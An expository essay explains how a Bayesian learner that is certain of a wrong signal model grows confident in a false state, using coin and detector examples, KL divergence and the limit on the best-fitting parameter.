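# Bayesian learning with full certainty in one model of the evidence: how confidence in a wrong answer grows while the data stop fitting

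## Background: a learner that is certain how its evidence arises

Bayesian learning is a mathematical account of how to revise beliefs as evidence comes in. A learner starts with a probability for each thing that might be true, makes an observation, and recalculates the probabilities with a formula called Bayes' rule. Statisticians use the rule to estimate quantities from data, and economists use it to model how people form opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether it describes rational thought in general.

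Besides the starting probabilities, the formula requires a description of how the evidence arises, which the learner must supply. It specifies how probable each observation would be under each possibility. Textbooks usually assume that this description is exactly right, but a learner can be completely sure of a wrong one. The formula can then make the learner nearly certain of a false answer, even as the accumulating evidence forms a pattern that the learner considered almost impossible.

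### States, signals and Bayes's rule

Suppose that one of two bent coins lies on a table. Coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 30%. They look alike, so a learner can only find out which coin it is by watching someone toss it. The identity of the coin is the *state* (statisticians say *parameter*), and each toss is a *signal*, an observation that bears on the state. The learner's probabilities for A and B are its *prior* before the first toss and its *posterior* after some tosses. Its *signal model* (statisticians say *likelihood*) specifies how probable each signal is in each state, which here includes the figures of 70% and 30%. The model also assumes that the tosses are independent given the coin, so one toss has no influence on the next.

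Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one state divided by that of another:

P(A | signal) / P(B | signal) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(signal | A) / P(signal | B)]

The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the likelihood ratio, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* presents the rule in this form. Savage (1972) derives the same form in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, which did much to establish the reading of probability as personal degree of belief.

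Suppose the learner starts at even odds and the first toss comes up heads. Heads has probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, so the odds of A rise from 1 to 7/3, which is a probability of 70%. A second head multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49/9, which is a probability of about 84%. If the third toss comes up tails, it multiplies the odds by 3/7 and brings them back to 7/3. Multiplying the odds is the same as adding to their logarithm, so each head adds about 0.85 to the natural log odds of A and each tail subtracts the same amount. After any number of tosses, the log odds are their starting value plus the sum of these changes.

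### Doubt about the state and doubt about the signals

The learner at the table is unsure only about which coin it has. It is certain that coin A lands heads 70% of the time. A less trusting learner might doubt that figure, because whoever measured the coins could have been careless or swapped the labels.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, distinguish these doubts by giving the learner a separate probability distribution over the unknown chance of each signal in each state. Their "standard model", the usual one in economic work on learning, is the special case where that distribution puts all its weight on a single number. They suspect that real people are rarely so certain. For example, an economist who believes that peer effects are small is likely to question the data or the method of a study that finds such effects,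 and so give its estimate less weight. The economist is then revising beliefs about the signal as well as about peer effects.

It is easy to miss the difference between the doubts if one looks only at what a learner forecasts. The *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to the next signals, averaged over its current beliefs:

P(next signal | data) = sum over states of P(next signal | state) × P(state | data)

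When the learner with the two bent coins considers them equally likely, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is one half. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair gives the same forecast. Savage describes a more extreme case, in which a person knows that a trick penny always falls heads or always falls tails but has no idea which. This person is also sure that heads has probability one half on the first toss. After one toss, the believer in the fair coin still forecasts 50%, and always will, because no toss can change that person's certainty that the coin is fair. The person with the trick penny is now certain of every future toss. The learner with the bent coins, if it saw a head, forecasts heads at 58%, and after a second head at about 64%. Its forecast always stays between 30% and 70% because it is an average of those two numbers.

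A *dogmatic learner* is one that gives probability one to its signal model and zero to every alternative. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes built around the same kind of two-state example, uses the word for an agent with a single fixed view of how the signals arise. The label has nothing to do with the state, about which a dogmatic learner may be perfectly open-minded. What makes the attitude so durable is a line of arithmetic. For any hypothesis H with prior probability zero,

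P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data) = 0 × P(data | H) / P(data) = 0

so long as the data themselves have positive probability. If an event seems virtually impossible at the start, Savage remarks, "no evidence whatsoever can lend it credibility". The same holds when the unknown is a continuous quantity such as the bias of a coin: a person who is sure that the bias does not lie in some range will never come to think that it does, whatever the tosses. For the dogmatic learner, then, the hypothesis "coin A actually lands heads 60% of the time" starts at zero and stays there. The learner has not weighed that hypothesis and found it wanting. Its calculations simply contain no term for it.

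Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, attribute this certainty to an idealised agent that learns only by Bayes's rule, not to their colleagues. The agent is certain that some parameter value in its model is the exact and complete truth. The scientist who wrote the model down usually does not believe this, but can still run a calculation that assumes it.

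### When the model is wrong

The dogmatic learner's certainty does no harm if its model is right, as when coin A does land heads 70% of the time and coin B 30%. Problems arise when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that none of its parameter values matches the process that produces the data. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) treats a model as a collection of probability distributions over signals, one for each parameter value, and calls the model correctly specified if the collection includes the true distribution. If the coin on the table in fact lands heads 60% of the time, the learner's model is misspecified, because it includes only 70% and 30%.

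This fault differs from a bad prior over the states. Evidence can still correct a learner who gives coin A one chance in a thousand when the coin is A, because the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Ten more heads than tails are enough to make A the favourite. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, none of the possibilities the learner considers correctly describes how the coin behaves. The learner may still end up with a true belief about the state, since the coin might really be A with a label that overstates its bias. Gelman and Shalizi say the possible damage to the quantity of interest ranges from nothing to profound, depending on how the model is wrong.

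Esponda and Pouzo give two reasons people use wrong models. People have biases they do not notice, such as overconfidence or treating correlated reports as independent. They also simplify on purpose, because the real process is too complicated to write down. Deliberately simplified models are everywhere. According to Gelman and Shalizi, every model used in social science is false, and an analyst with a fairly moderate amount of data could often reject any of them with as much confidence as desired. If they are right, whether a model is misspecified is seldom the interesting question.

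### Why learners expect to find the truth

The dogmatic set-up nevertheless became standard, in large part because of a theorem showing that a Bayesian learner that does not rule out the truth can expect to find it.

The theorem rests on the law of large numbers, which concerns averages over many independent repetitions. As a coin is tossed more times, the share of heads settles near its probability of heads. For coin A, the share will typically miss 70% by four or five percentage points in 100 tosses, and by about half a point in 10,000. The weak form of the law is that the probability of missing by more than any fixed margin shrinks towards zero. The strong form is that the share converges to 70% with probability one.

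Savage's proof applies the weak law of large numbers to the running sum of log likelihood ratios. Suppose the coin is A. Each toss then adds 0.85 to the log odds of A with probability 0.7 and subtracts 0.85 with probability 0.3, an average gain of about 0.34 per toss. The total after n tosses will therefore very probably be close to 0.34 × n. After 100 tosses, that is about 34, or odds of roughly 500 trillion to one in favour of A.

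The argument does not depend on these particular numbers, since the average gain is positive whenever the states differ in the signals they produce. The inverted likelihood ratio measures how far a toss favours B. When the coin is A, the average of this ratio is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 7/3 = 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average log ratio in favour of B is at most log 1, or zero. It equals zero only if the ratio never varies, which means that the two coins behave identically. As data accumulate, a true state with a positive prior probability therefore becomes ever more probable relative to every rival that can be distinguished from it. Savage adds that the person can work this out before seeing any data, and so knows in advance that they are almost certain to become convinced of the truth.

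The mathematician Joseph Doob had already reached a more general result in 1949 by a different method, on which he had lectured at a colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948 (Locker, 2009, *Doob at Lyon*). His theorem covers states that vary continuously, such as a coin's unknown bias, as well as short lists of states. It assumes that the true parameter is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, that independent signals are then generated from it, and that the parameter is *identifiable*, meaning that no two values produce the same distribution of signals. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the true value. Doob's own justification was hardly even a sketch, according to *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), which supplies a full proof.

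The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian learner's current probability for a hypothesis equals its expectation of that probability after the next signal. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between fixed bounds must converge. The limit follows from the law of large numbers. An endless run of signals reveals the long-run frequency of every kind of signal, these frequencies determine the distribution, and by identifiability the distribution determines the parameter.

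Many economic models assume that everyone starts from the same prior, and economists have used these results to defend that assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the typical defence appeals to learning. If each person will find the truth, people who see the same evidence must end up agreeing, however far apart they began. Liang lists the persistence of real disagreement among the reasons to doubt that the standard set-up describes actual people.

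### What the promise depends on

Doob's theorem guarantees that learning succeeds with probability one, but that probability comes from the learner's prior. The theorem holds for a learner who is certain that a coin's bias is exactly 50%, but only because all other biases together have prior probability zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such a set. Miller replies to critics who make this point that it is an objection to a poorly chosen prior. Someone who spreads the prior over every possible bias can use the theorem to guarantee learning almost everywhere. Miller grants, though, that the theorem never establishes whether learning will succeed at any particular value, and that when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, the set of values where learning fails can be very large even under a prior that looks sensible.

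A wide prior over the parameter does not help if the model leaves out the true process. Savage's and Doob's results both depend on the assumption that the signals come from one of the distributions in the learner's model. Esponda and Pouzo identify the step that fails without this assumption. Doob's convergence holds under the probabilities that the learner itself assigns to streams of data, which are its signal model averaged over its prior. Actual data follow the true process, and when no parameter value matches that process, a guarantee under the learner's probabilities need not hold for the actual data.

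The learner gets no warning of this. As Gelman and Shalizi observe, an agent whose prior excludes the truth still thinks that Doob's theorem applies to it, and it gives probability zero to the data streams on which it would fail to converge. With the 60% coin, the dogmatic learner is certain that the share of heads will approach either 70% or 30%, so it gives probability zero to a long-run share of 60%. But any finite run of tosses could occur by chance under either state, so Bayes's rule never requires dividing by zero and gives a well-defined posterior after every toss.

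### Measuring the distance between a model and the truth

Saying that 60% is "closer" to 70% than to 30% calls for a measure of closeness that suits probabilities. The one that fits Bayes's rule is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence: the average log-likelihood per observation that a model loses against the true process. For a coin whose true probability of heads is p, and a model that puts it at r, the formula that Esponda and Pouzo give comes to

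KL(p‖r) = p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The divergence is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that actually happens. It can also change when the coin and the model swap probabilities, so it is not a true distance in the mathematical sense. The divergence is 0.51 for a fair coin and a model of 90% heads, but 0.37 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a model of a fair coin. Savage's average gain of 0.34 per toss is also a divergence, that of the 30% model from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Savage called the quantity "information", a usage he traced to the work of Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener on communication.

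For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the model of coin A has a divergence of 0.023 and the model of coin B has one of 0.192. Over 100 typical tosses, the correct description makes the observed sequence about ten times as probable as coin A does, and about 200 million times as probable as coin B does. Both states on the learner's list fit worse than the truth, and the gap widens with every toss. But Bayes's rule compares the two states only with each other. Coin A makes the sequence some 20 million times as probable as coin B does, so the learner's belief will settle on coin A.

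## Follow the belief signal by signal: a worked example

The learner who watched a 60% coin became confident that it was coin A, and may well have been right. A misspecified model can also lead a learner to the wrong state. We can follow this in numbers with the simplest version of the economists' standard model, which Acemoglu and colleagues work through before they relax it.

### The two-state model

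There are two states, A and B, and each signal is either *a* or *b*. The learner is certain that *a* has probability p in state A and 1 − p in state B, for a known p above one half. Each *a* therefore favours A exactly as much as each *b* favours B. In the bent-coin example, p was 0.7 and *a* was heads.

Suppose that n signals have arrived and r of them are *a*. The probability of that sequence is p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r) in state A and (1 − p)^r × p^(n − r) in state B. Dividing one by the other gives

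P(data | A) / P(data | B) = [p / (1 − p)]^(2r − n)

The exponent 2r − n is the *lead* of *a*, the number of *a* signals minus the number of *b* signals. With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

If the long-run share of *a* signals is above one half, the lead and the odds grow without limit, and the learner's belief in A goes to one. If the share is below one half, the belief goes to zero. The value of p affects only how fast this happens, and the prior only delays it. With p = 0.6, a lead of 35 outweighs prior odds of a million to one against A.

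When the model is right, the learner ends up believing the true state, as Savage proved. But the formula gives an equally firm answer when the long-run frequency is 51% or 99%, even though the model rules out both.

The dividing line falls at one half only because the two states mirror each other. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a lopsided example. One person is sure that *a* makes up at least 75% of signals in state A, and that *b* makes up at least 75% in state B. A second person agrees about state A but is sure that *b* makes up at least 99% of signals in state B. If *a* then turns up 24.5% of the time, the first person becomes certain of B, where they consider that frequency normal. The second becomes certain of A, because 24.5% is slightly closer to 75% than to 1% by the KL measure.

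### A detector that ignores the state

In the running example, p is 0.6 and the learner starts at even odds between states A and B. The signals are readings from a detector. The learner is certain that the detector shows *a* on 60% of readings in state A and on 40% in state B. The true state is B, but the detector is broken and shows *a* on 55% of readings in either state, so its readings carry no information about the state.

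Each *a* multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each *b* divides them by 1.5. The table follows a typical run, in which exactly 55% of the readings are *a*. It also compares the count of *a* with the count the learner expects in state A, the state it favours. The standard deviation, about 4.9 for 100 readings, measures how much such a count usually differs from its expected value by chance.

| Readings | *a* signals | Odds for A | Count expected in state A | Shortfall in standard deviations | Probability of so low a count in state A |
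|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 58 to 1 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 600 | 3.2 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 10^176 to 1 | 6,000 | 10.2 | 2 × 10^−24 |

After 100 readings, the learner is 98% sure of A, and a count of 55 is unremarkable for a detector that averages 60 in state A. After 1,000 readings, the learner is more certain of A than is reasonable, while the count would already make a statistician suspect the detector. By 10,000 readings, the odds in favour of A have 177 digits, even though the count is practically impossible in state A.

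The learner is right that state B fits even worse. If the state were B, it would expect only 40 *a* signals in 100, and the observed counts exceed the expected ones by 3.1, 9.7 and 30.6 standard deviations.

### Why the misfit cancels

Suppose an engineer knows that the detector is broken and correctly describes it as showing *a* 55% of the time. Over 1,000 typical readings, the engineer's description makes the sequence about 170 times as probable as state A does, and about 7 × 10^19 times as probable as state B does. By Bayes's rule, the odds of A are the second number divided by the first, which gives the 4 × 10^17 in the table. The engineer's description cancels out in this division, so the learner's odds don't show how much worse both states fit the data than the truth does.

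The same subtraction works for each reading in terms of KL divergence. The divergence from the detector's true behaviour is 0.0457 for state B and 0.0051 for state A. The difference, 0.0405 when calculated from the unrounded values, is the average gain in the log odds of A per reading. Evidence against the model, even in its better state, builds up at only 0.0051 per reading, so confidence in A grows about eight times as fast. After 900 readings, the odds of A over B have passed 10^15, while the engineer's description is about 100 times as probable as state A, which would persuade most people to call a repairer.

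The factor of eight depends on the numbers chosen here. If the detector showed *a* on 51% of readings, the learner would still end up certain of A, but the log odds of A would gain only 0.0081 per reading, while the evidence against the model would grow about twice as fast, at 0.0166.

Another way to see the cancellation is to pair off the signals. An *a* and a *b* together leave the odds where they were, so only the lead matters, and very different sets of readings can produce the same lead of 100:

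| Readings | *a* signals | *b* signals | Odds for A | Count of *a* compared with state A's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 8.2 standard deviations above |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | exactly as predicted |
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 3.2 standard deviations below |
| 100,000 | 50,050 | 49,950 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 64 standard deviations below |

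The run of 500 readings looks like state A, while the run of 100,000 looks like flips of a fair coin. Telling them apart requires both the lead and the total number of readings, but the learner's belief about the state does not depend on the total.

### What the learner expects next

The error is easier to see in the learner's forecasts than in its odds. Its probability that the next reading will be *a* starts at 50%. When *a* has a lead of three, the forecast is 55.4%, which is almost exactly right by accident. As the learner grows surer of A, the forecast rises past the true frequency, reaching 59.7% after 100 typical readings and then staying at 60%. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, the forecast can only settle at p or 1 − p, however long the learner watches.

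All this data has not improved the learner's forecasts. Its first forecast of 50% was five points too low, and its final forecast of 60% is five points too high. By KL divergence, the final forecast is very slightly worse.

The learner expected 6,000 *a* signals and saw 5,500. Acemoglu and colleagues say that it attributes the difference to sampling variation, however large the sample and however improbable the result. Its model allows no other explanation. A count of 5,500 has a tiny probability in state A and a far smaller one in state B, so the learner concludes that the state is A and that it has seen a very unlikely sample. It forecasts 6,000 *a* signals in the next 10,000 readings, with no surplus to offset the shortfall, which would bring the overall share up to 57.5%. When another 5,500 arrive instead, it becomes even more confident in A and again forecasts 6,000.

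A learner can be confident in the wrong state even when the data fit its model. If it is certain that p is 0.55, its odds for A are about 500 million to one after 1,000 typical readings from the broken detector. The count is exactly what it expects in state A, and its forecasts are now as good as the engineer's. Its only mistake is to think that the detector would behave differently in state B, and it cannot discover this from readings taken only in state B. A learner who is certain that p is 0.9 reaches odds of 3.5 billion to one after only 100 readings, when the count is already almost 12 standard deviations below what it expects in state A.

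These learners disagree about the detector but still agree on the wrong state. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the same work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) prove that people who are certain of different values of p, all above one half, can expect to end up in agreement. The working paper also uses the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to explain why good forecasts may be little comfort. People in that dispute needed to know whether the weapons existed, which they could not have learned from a correct forecast of how often news about the weapons would appear.

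### Too much of a good signal

The broken detector shows *a* less often than state A predicts. Suppose instead that *a* appears more often than predicted, in 90 of the first 100 readings. The lead is then 80, and the odds for A are about 10^14 to one, although the probability of exactly 90 *a* signals in state A is only about 2 × 10^−11. With 60 *a* signals, the most likely number in state A, the odds would be only 3,300 to one. The learner therefore becomes far more confident in A after a result that is almost impossible in state A than after the most likely one.

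Acemoglu and colleagues think that sensible people do not reason like this, and they illustrate it with two stories. In one, a university president must decide on a promotion in an unfamiliar field. The department head says that one journal publishes only exceptional work and another publishes minor contributions. The candidate has three articles in each, and the president approves. Two more articles in the exceptional journal would make the president more eager to promote the candidate. But as the number of extra articles grew toward 2,000, the president would at some point stop believing that the journal is so selective, and would give its articles less weight.

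The other story concerns a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at one site have strong evidence of one, and residue at three sites would look like proof. But if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to wonder whether their instruments are faulty, or are responding to another compound or to the local geography, rather than conclude that every building houses a nuclear facility.

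Both stories show that more of a favourable signal can reasonably lower one's confidence. The dogmatic learner's confidence can never fall after an *a*, because the thousandth *a* multiplies the odds by 1.5 just as the first did. For it to fall, the learner would need to leave some probability for other ways the signals could arise, as Acemoglu and colleagues go on to do. The stories are not evidence about how people behave, and both are easy cases because 2,000 articles is obviously absurd. A detector that shows *a* on 55% of readings instead of 60% looks ordinary to anyone who isn't keeping count.

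The learner would also need to allow that it may be wrong about which state a signal supports. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which a learner mistakes the most common signal in the true state for evidence of a different state. Each occurrence of that signal moves the learner's belief toward the wrong state, and the belief converges to certainty.

### When the signals hardly lean either way

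The broken detector reports *a* more often than *b*, so with enough readings the learner will almost surely favour A. After 100 readings, there is still about a 13% chance that *b* is ahead by luck and the learner correctly favours B. After 1,000 readings, that chance is below one in a thousand.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) has a similar example with a learner who is certain that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, the learner will settle on 80%, the nearer of the two, but this takes much longer than it would if the coin really landed heads 80% of the time. After 50 tosses, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that the learner does not favor 80%, which is thousands of times higher than it would be with a true 80% coin.

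The learner can become nearly certain even when the signals favor neither hypothesis. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, apply the running example's two hypotheses, 40% and 60%, to a fair coin, so both are equally wrong. With 1,000 tosses, the learner's probability for the 60% hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets. With 10,000 tosses this falls to 9%, and with a million to less than 1%. In the remaining datasets, the learner is nearly certain of the 40% hypothesis half the time and of the 60% hypothesis the other half.

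This happens because the odds depend on the lead of heads over tails, however small that lead is as a share of the tosses. In n tosses of a fair coin, the lead is typically about the square root of n, in either direction. With 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 either way is not unusual, and it gives odds of 4 × 10^17 to one.

Making one hypothesis slightly better than the other does not fix this quickly. Yang and Zhu replace 40% with 42%, which is closer to the truth than 60% is, so the learner will eventually favor it. With 1,000 tosses, the learner still gives the worse hypothesis a probability above 99% in about 15% of datasets. This mistake occurs in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

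Yang and Zhu used the coin example to explain a puzzle in biology. Biologists use Bayes's rule to work out from DNA how species are related. The possible family trees are the states, and each position in the DNA sequences is a signal. The signal model is a knowingly simplified description of how DNA changes over time. One of the earliest such calculations, for five species of great ape, gave a sensible tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions. Many later analyses produced probabilities of 100%, so many that biologists commonly report only probabilities below 100%. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because different models of DNA change can yield conflicting trees from the same data.

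In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA in which some positions change faster than others, then analysed it with a model that assumes the same rate everywhere. With 10,000 positions, a wrong tree received a probability above 99% in about 17% of the datasets, although the true tree would win with enough data. A competing explanation for the high probabilities in real studies is that neighbouring positions in DNA may influence each other, so a model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that this should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes, but the more extreme probabilities come from the DNA between those genes. They suggest only that a major cause may be that the trees fit the data almost equally badly, which seems about as much as a simulation can support.

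*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same pattern outside biology, in prominent macroeconomics and neuroscience studies where nearly all the probability went to a single model even though other measures of fit showed no large differences.

### How a mistake about one source spreads to others

Whether more detectors would help a learner with a broken one depends on how the learner judges the new ones. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) models a person who is certain but wrong about the biases of some familiar sources, and has an open mind about unfamiliar ones. The main example is a manager who judges the productivity of employees from a minority group. The manager relies on personal impressions, senior raters and a standard algorithm, and thinks their biases are known. New committee members then join, and the manager has to work out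 how harsh or generous each of them is.

In every period the manager assesses a new employee, whose productivity ω comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The rating from source i is

X_i = b_i + ω + ε_i

where b_i is the bias of the source and ε_i is random error. The manager never revises b_i for a familiar source, and learns the biases of the new sources by comparing their ratings with the familiar ones.

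Suppose one familiar rater marks everyone down by one unit, with random error of variance one, and the manager is certain that this rater is impartial. The ratings average −1, but the manager expects them to average zero. Productivity and random error have the same variance, so the manager attributes half of each low rating to a weak employee and half to error. The employees rated so far seem to average −0.5, although the manager remains certain that employees in general average zero. As with the broken detector, the manager attributes a permanent discrepancy to chance.

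A new rater arrives who really is impartial, and whose ratings average zero. The manager thinks these employees average −0.5, so the new rater seems half a unit too generous. The manager corrects for this supposed generosity and ends up underestimating every employee by half a unit.

When the random errors of the sources are independent, He and colleagues show that the manager makes the same mistake about every unfamiliar source, by the amount

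(sum of ν_i × Δ_i) / (1 + sum of ν_i)

Both sums run over the familiar sources. Δ_i is the manager's error about the bias of source i, and ν_i is the source's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its random error. In the example both equal one, which gives one half. The manager's estimates of productivity are off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

This formula has no term for the unfamiliar sources. A hundred impartial newcomers would leave the manager's estimates exactly as wrong as one does, because the manager would calibrate each of them against the same faulty standard. He and colleagues prove that this holds for the manager's estimates even when the sources' errors are correlated. They conclude that adding lesser-known members of the minority group to an evaluation panel will not reduce discrimination by this route, though it might help in other ways.

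Making a familiar source more precise can also increase the manager's mistake. If the harsh rater's error variance fell from one to a quarter, the mistake would grow from 0.5 to 0.8, because the manager would attribute more of each low rating to the employee. With several familiar sources, errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Suppose there are two familiar raters, each with a precision of one, and the manager's errors about them are +1 and −1. The errors cancel, and the manager judges everyone else correctly. Correcting the manager about only one of these raters would create an overall error of one third.

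All of this assumes that the manager knows exactly how noisy the ratings are and how they vary together. He and colleagues also consider a manager who has to learn this from the data. The unexplained discrepancies then make the ratings look noisier than they are, so the manager relies on them less and the estimates of productivity improve somewhat. The mistaken beliefs about the newcomers do not change. But the manager's caution depends on the discrepancies. A training programme that removes some of the manager's errors can also remove some of this caution and make the estimates worse than before.

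## Find the parameter on which the belief will settle

Multiplying the odds signal by signal gives the learner's belief after any particular set of data, but there is a shorter way to find where the belief will end up. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, almost all the posterior probability gathers on a particular set of parameters as the sample grows, even if the model is incorrect. That set depends on the model, on where the prior puts its probability, and on how the signals really arise.

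The belief settles on the set of parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. Usually there is only one. Statisticians call it the *pseudo-true* parameter, but *best-fitting parameter* describes it better, since it may be far from the truth. In the version that Liang teaches, the learner splits its prior between A and B while the true value is a third value, C, and it becomes certain of whichever of A and B is closer to C in divergence. If the learner's options include the true value, that value has zero divergence and any value that predicts differently has more, so the theorem also covers learners whose model is right.

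*The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, gives conditions under which the posterior probability of one candidate in a finite list goes to one. Every candidate must have a positive prior probability and a finite divergence, and the favored candidate must have a smaller divergence than all the others.

### Working out the limit for a coin

To find the limit, list the candidates that have a positive prior probability, compute the divergence of each from the true process, and take the smallest. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and a learner who thinks that the chance of heads is 25%, 30%, 60% or 90%. For a fair coin and a candidate that puts the chance of heads at r, the divergence simplifies to

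KL(0.5‖r) = −½ log(4r(1 − r))

The table also gives the learner's beliefs after two runs in which exactly half the tosses are heads, if it starts with equal probabilities.

| Candidate | KL divergence from the fair coin | Posterior after 20 tosses | Posterior after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.144 | 6.3% | 0.0004% |
| 30% | 0.087 | 19.5% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 0.020 | 74.2% | 99.87% |
| 90% | 0.511 | 0.004% | 5 × 10^−20 % |

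The belief settles on 60%, so the learner becomes certain that a fair coin favours heads.

Esponda and Pouzo observe that, for a coin, the divergence falls as the candidate approaches the true frequency from either side. We therefore need to compare only the nearest candidate below the true frequency and the nearest one above it, which here are 30% and 60%. The same reasoning applies to a continuous range. A learner who is certain that the chance of heads lies between 60% and 90% will settle on 60%, the end of the range nearest the true frequency.

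The prior affects the limit only through the parameters it excludes. If this learner had given 60% a prior probability of zero, it would have settled on 30% and become certain that the coin favours tails. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertainty, specifies that the divergence must be minimised over the parameters that the prior supports, not over all those the model could express.

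### The nearest number can lose

In this example 60% is also the candidate closest to 50% in percentage points. But suppose a coin lands heads 67% of the time and the learner considers only 90% and 40%. The true frequency is closer to 90% (23 percentage points away) than to 40% (27 points away), but the divergence is smaller for 40% (0.148) than for 90% (0.196), so the belief settles on 40%. After 100 tosses with 67 heads, the odds are about 120 to one in favour of 40%.

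The belief settles on 40% because tails are rare under the 90% candidate. Each head multiplies the odds of 90% over 40% by 2.25, but each tail divides them by six. One tail cancels about 2.2 heads, and this coin produces only about two heads for every tail. The belief would settle on 90% only if the coin landed heads more than 68.8% of the time, which is above the 65% midpoint between the candidates.

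A candidate's probability generally falls sharply when something happens that the candidate makes very improbable. In the extreme case, the learner considers only a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads, and the real coin lands heads 99.9% of the time. The first tail takes 1,000 tosses on average, and by then the learner is usually almost certain that the coin always lands heads. That tail reduces this candidate's probability to zero, so the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair, and no later run of heads can change that.

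### Why every other candidate falls behind

The proof uses the same law of large numbers that Savage applied to learners with correct models. Call the best-fitting parameter θ* and compare it with any other candidate θ. The average log likelihood ratio of θ over θ* settles near KL(θ*) − KL(θ), the same kind of difference that gave the pace of learning for the broken detector. After n signals, this gives

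P(θ | data) / P(θ* | data) ≈ [P(θ) / P(θ*)] × exp(−n × [KL(θ) − KL(θ*)])

The bracket in the exponent is positive because θ* has the smallest divergence, so the odds of θ shrink exponentially. The prior odds are fixed, so the exponential factor eventually outweighs them. In the fair-coin example, the divergences for 30% and 60% differ by 0.067, so every 100 typical tosses divide the odds of 30% against 60% by about 800.

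That completes the argument if there are finitely many candidates. A continuous range contains infinitely many rivals, and the law of large numbers might take longer for some than for others, with no upper limit. Esponda and Pouzo's conditions rule this out by ensuring that the largest error over all parameters also shrinks to zero, so one can treat a whole set of rivals at once.

Suppose a closed set of parameters (one that includes its own boundary) contains no best-fitting parameter. Let ρ be the amount by which the smallest divergence in the set exceeds the smallest divergence in the whole model. Every parameter in the set has a likelihood, relative to the best fit, of at most about exp(−nρ).

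We also need to know that the best-fitting parameter has something to set against this, because a single point in a continuous range has no prior probability of its own. Its near neighbours supply it. Consider all parameters whose divergence is within some small amount δ of the minimum, and let m be their total prior probability. Together they contribute at least about m × exp(−nδ). Dividing the first quantity by the second shows that the posterior probability of the set is at most about

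(1/m) × exp(−n(ρ − δ))

We can make δ as small as we like to bring the rate closer to ρ, but fewer parameters qualify as neighbours, so m falls and the constant in front grows. For example, a learner with a uniform prior between 60% and 90% watches a fair coin. For the set of values of 65% or more, ρ is 0.027, and after 1,000 typical tosses exp(−nρ) is about 2 × 10^−12.

Maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method, picks the parameter that makes the data most probable. Esponda and Pouzo note that White proved in 1982 that, under a wrong model, this estimate converges to the same parameter as the Bayesian belief.

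### How much data it takes

The theorem describes a limit, and we can estimate when a learner gets there. Let d be the gap in divergence between the best candidate and its closest rival, and let s be the standard deviation of the change in their log odds from a single signal. After n signals, the log odds have drifted by about n × d towards the better candidate, and chance has moved them by about s × √n in either direction. The two amounts are equal when n reaches (s/d)².

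| True frequency | Candidates | Gap d | Standard deviation s | Signals until drift matches chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% and 60% | 0.041 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 67% | 40% and 90% | 0.048 | 1.22 | 650 |
| 50% | 42% and 60% | 0.0074 | 0.36 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 40% and 60% | 0 | 0.41 | never |

The first row describes the broken detector. At the number of signals in the last column, the worse candidate is still ahead in about one in six data sets. Reducing that to one in a hundred takes five to six times as many signals, or about 13,000 tosses for the coin in the third row. This is why the 60% hypothesis could beat the better 42% hypothesis so often in the last section, and with near-certainty.

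A learner in this position can't tell from its own posterior that the leading candidates fit almost equally well. Huggins (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, warns that when several wrong models fit almost equally well, Bayesian model selection can be highly unstable and produce contradictory findings. The paper proposes resampling the data many times, computing a posterior from each new sample and averaging the results. This makes the conclusions more stable, but somewhat too cautious if one of the models is right.

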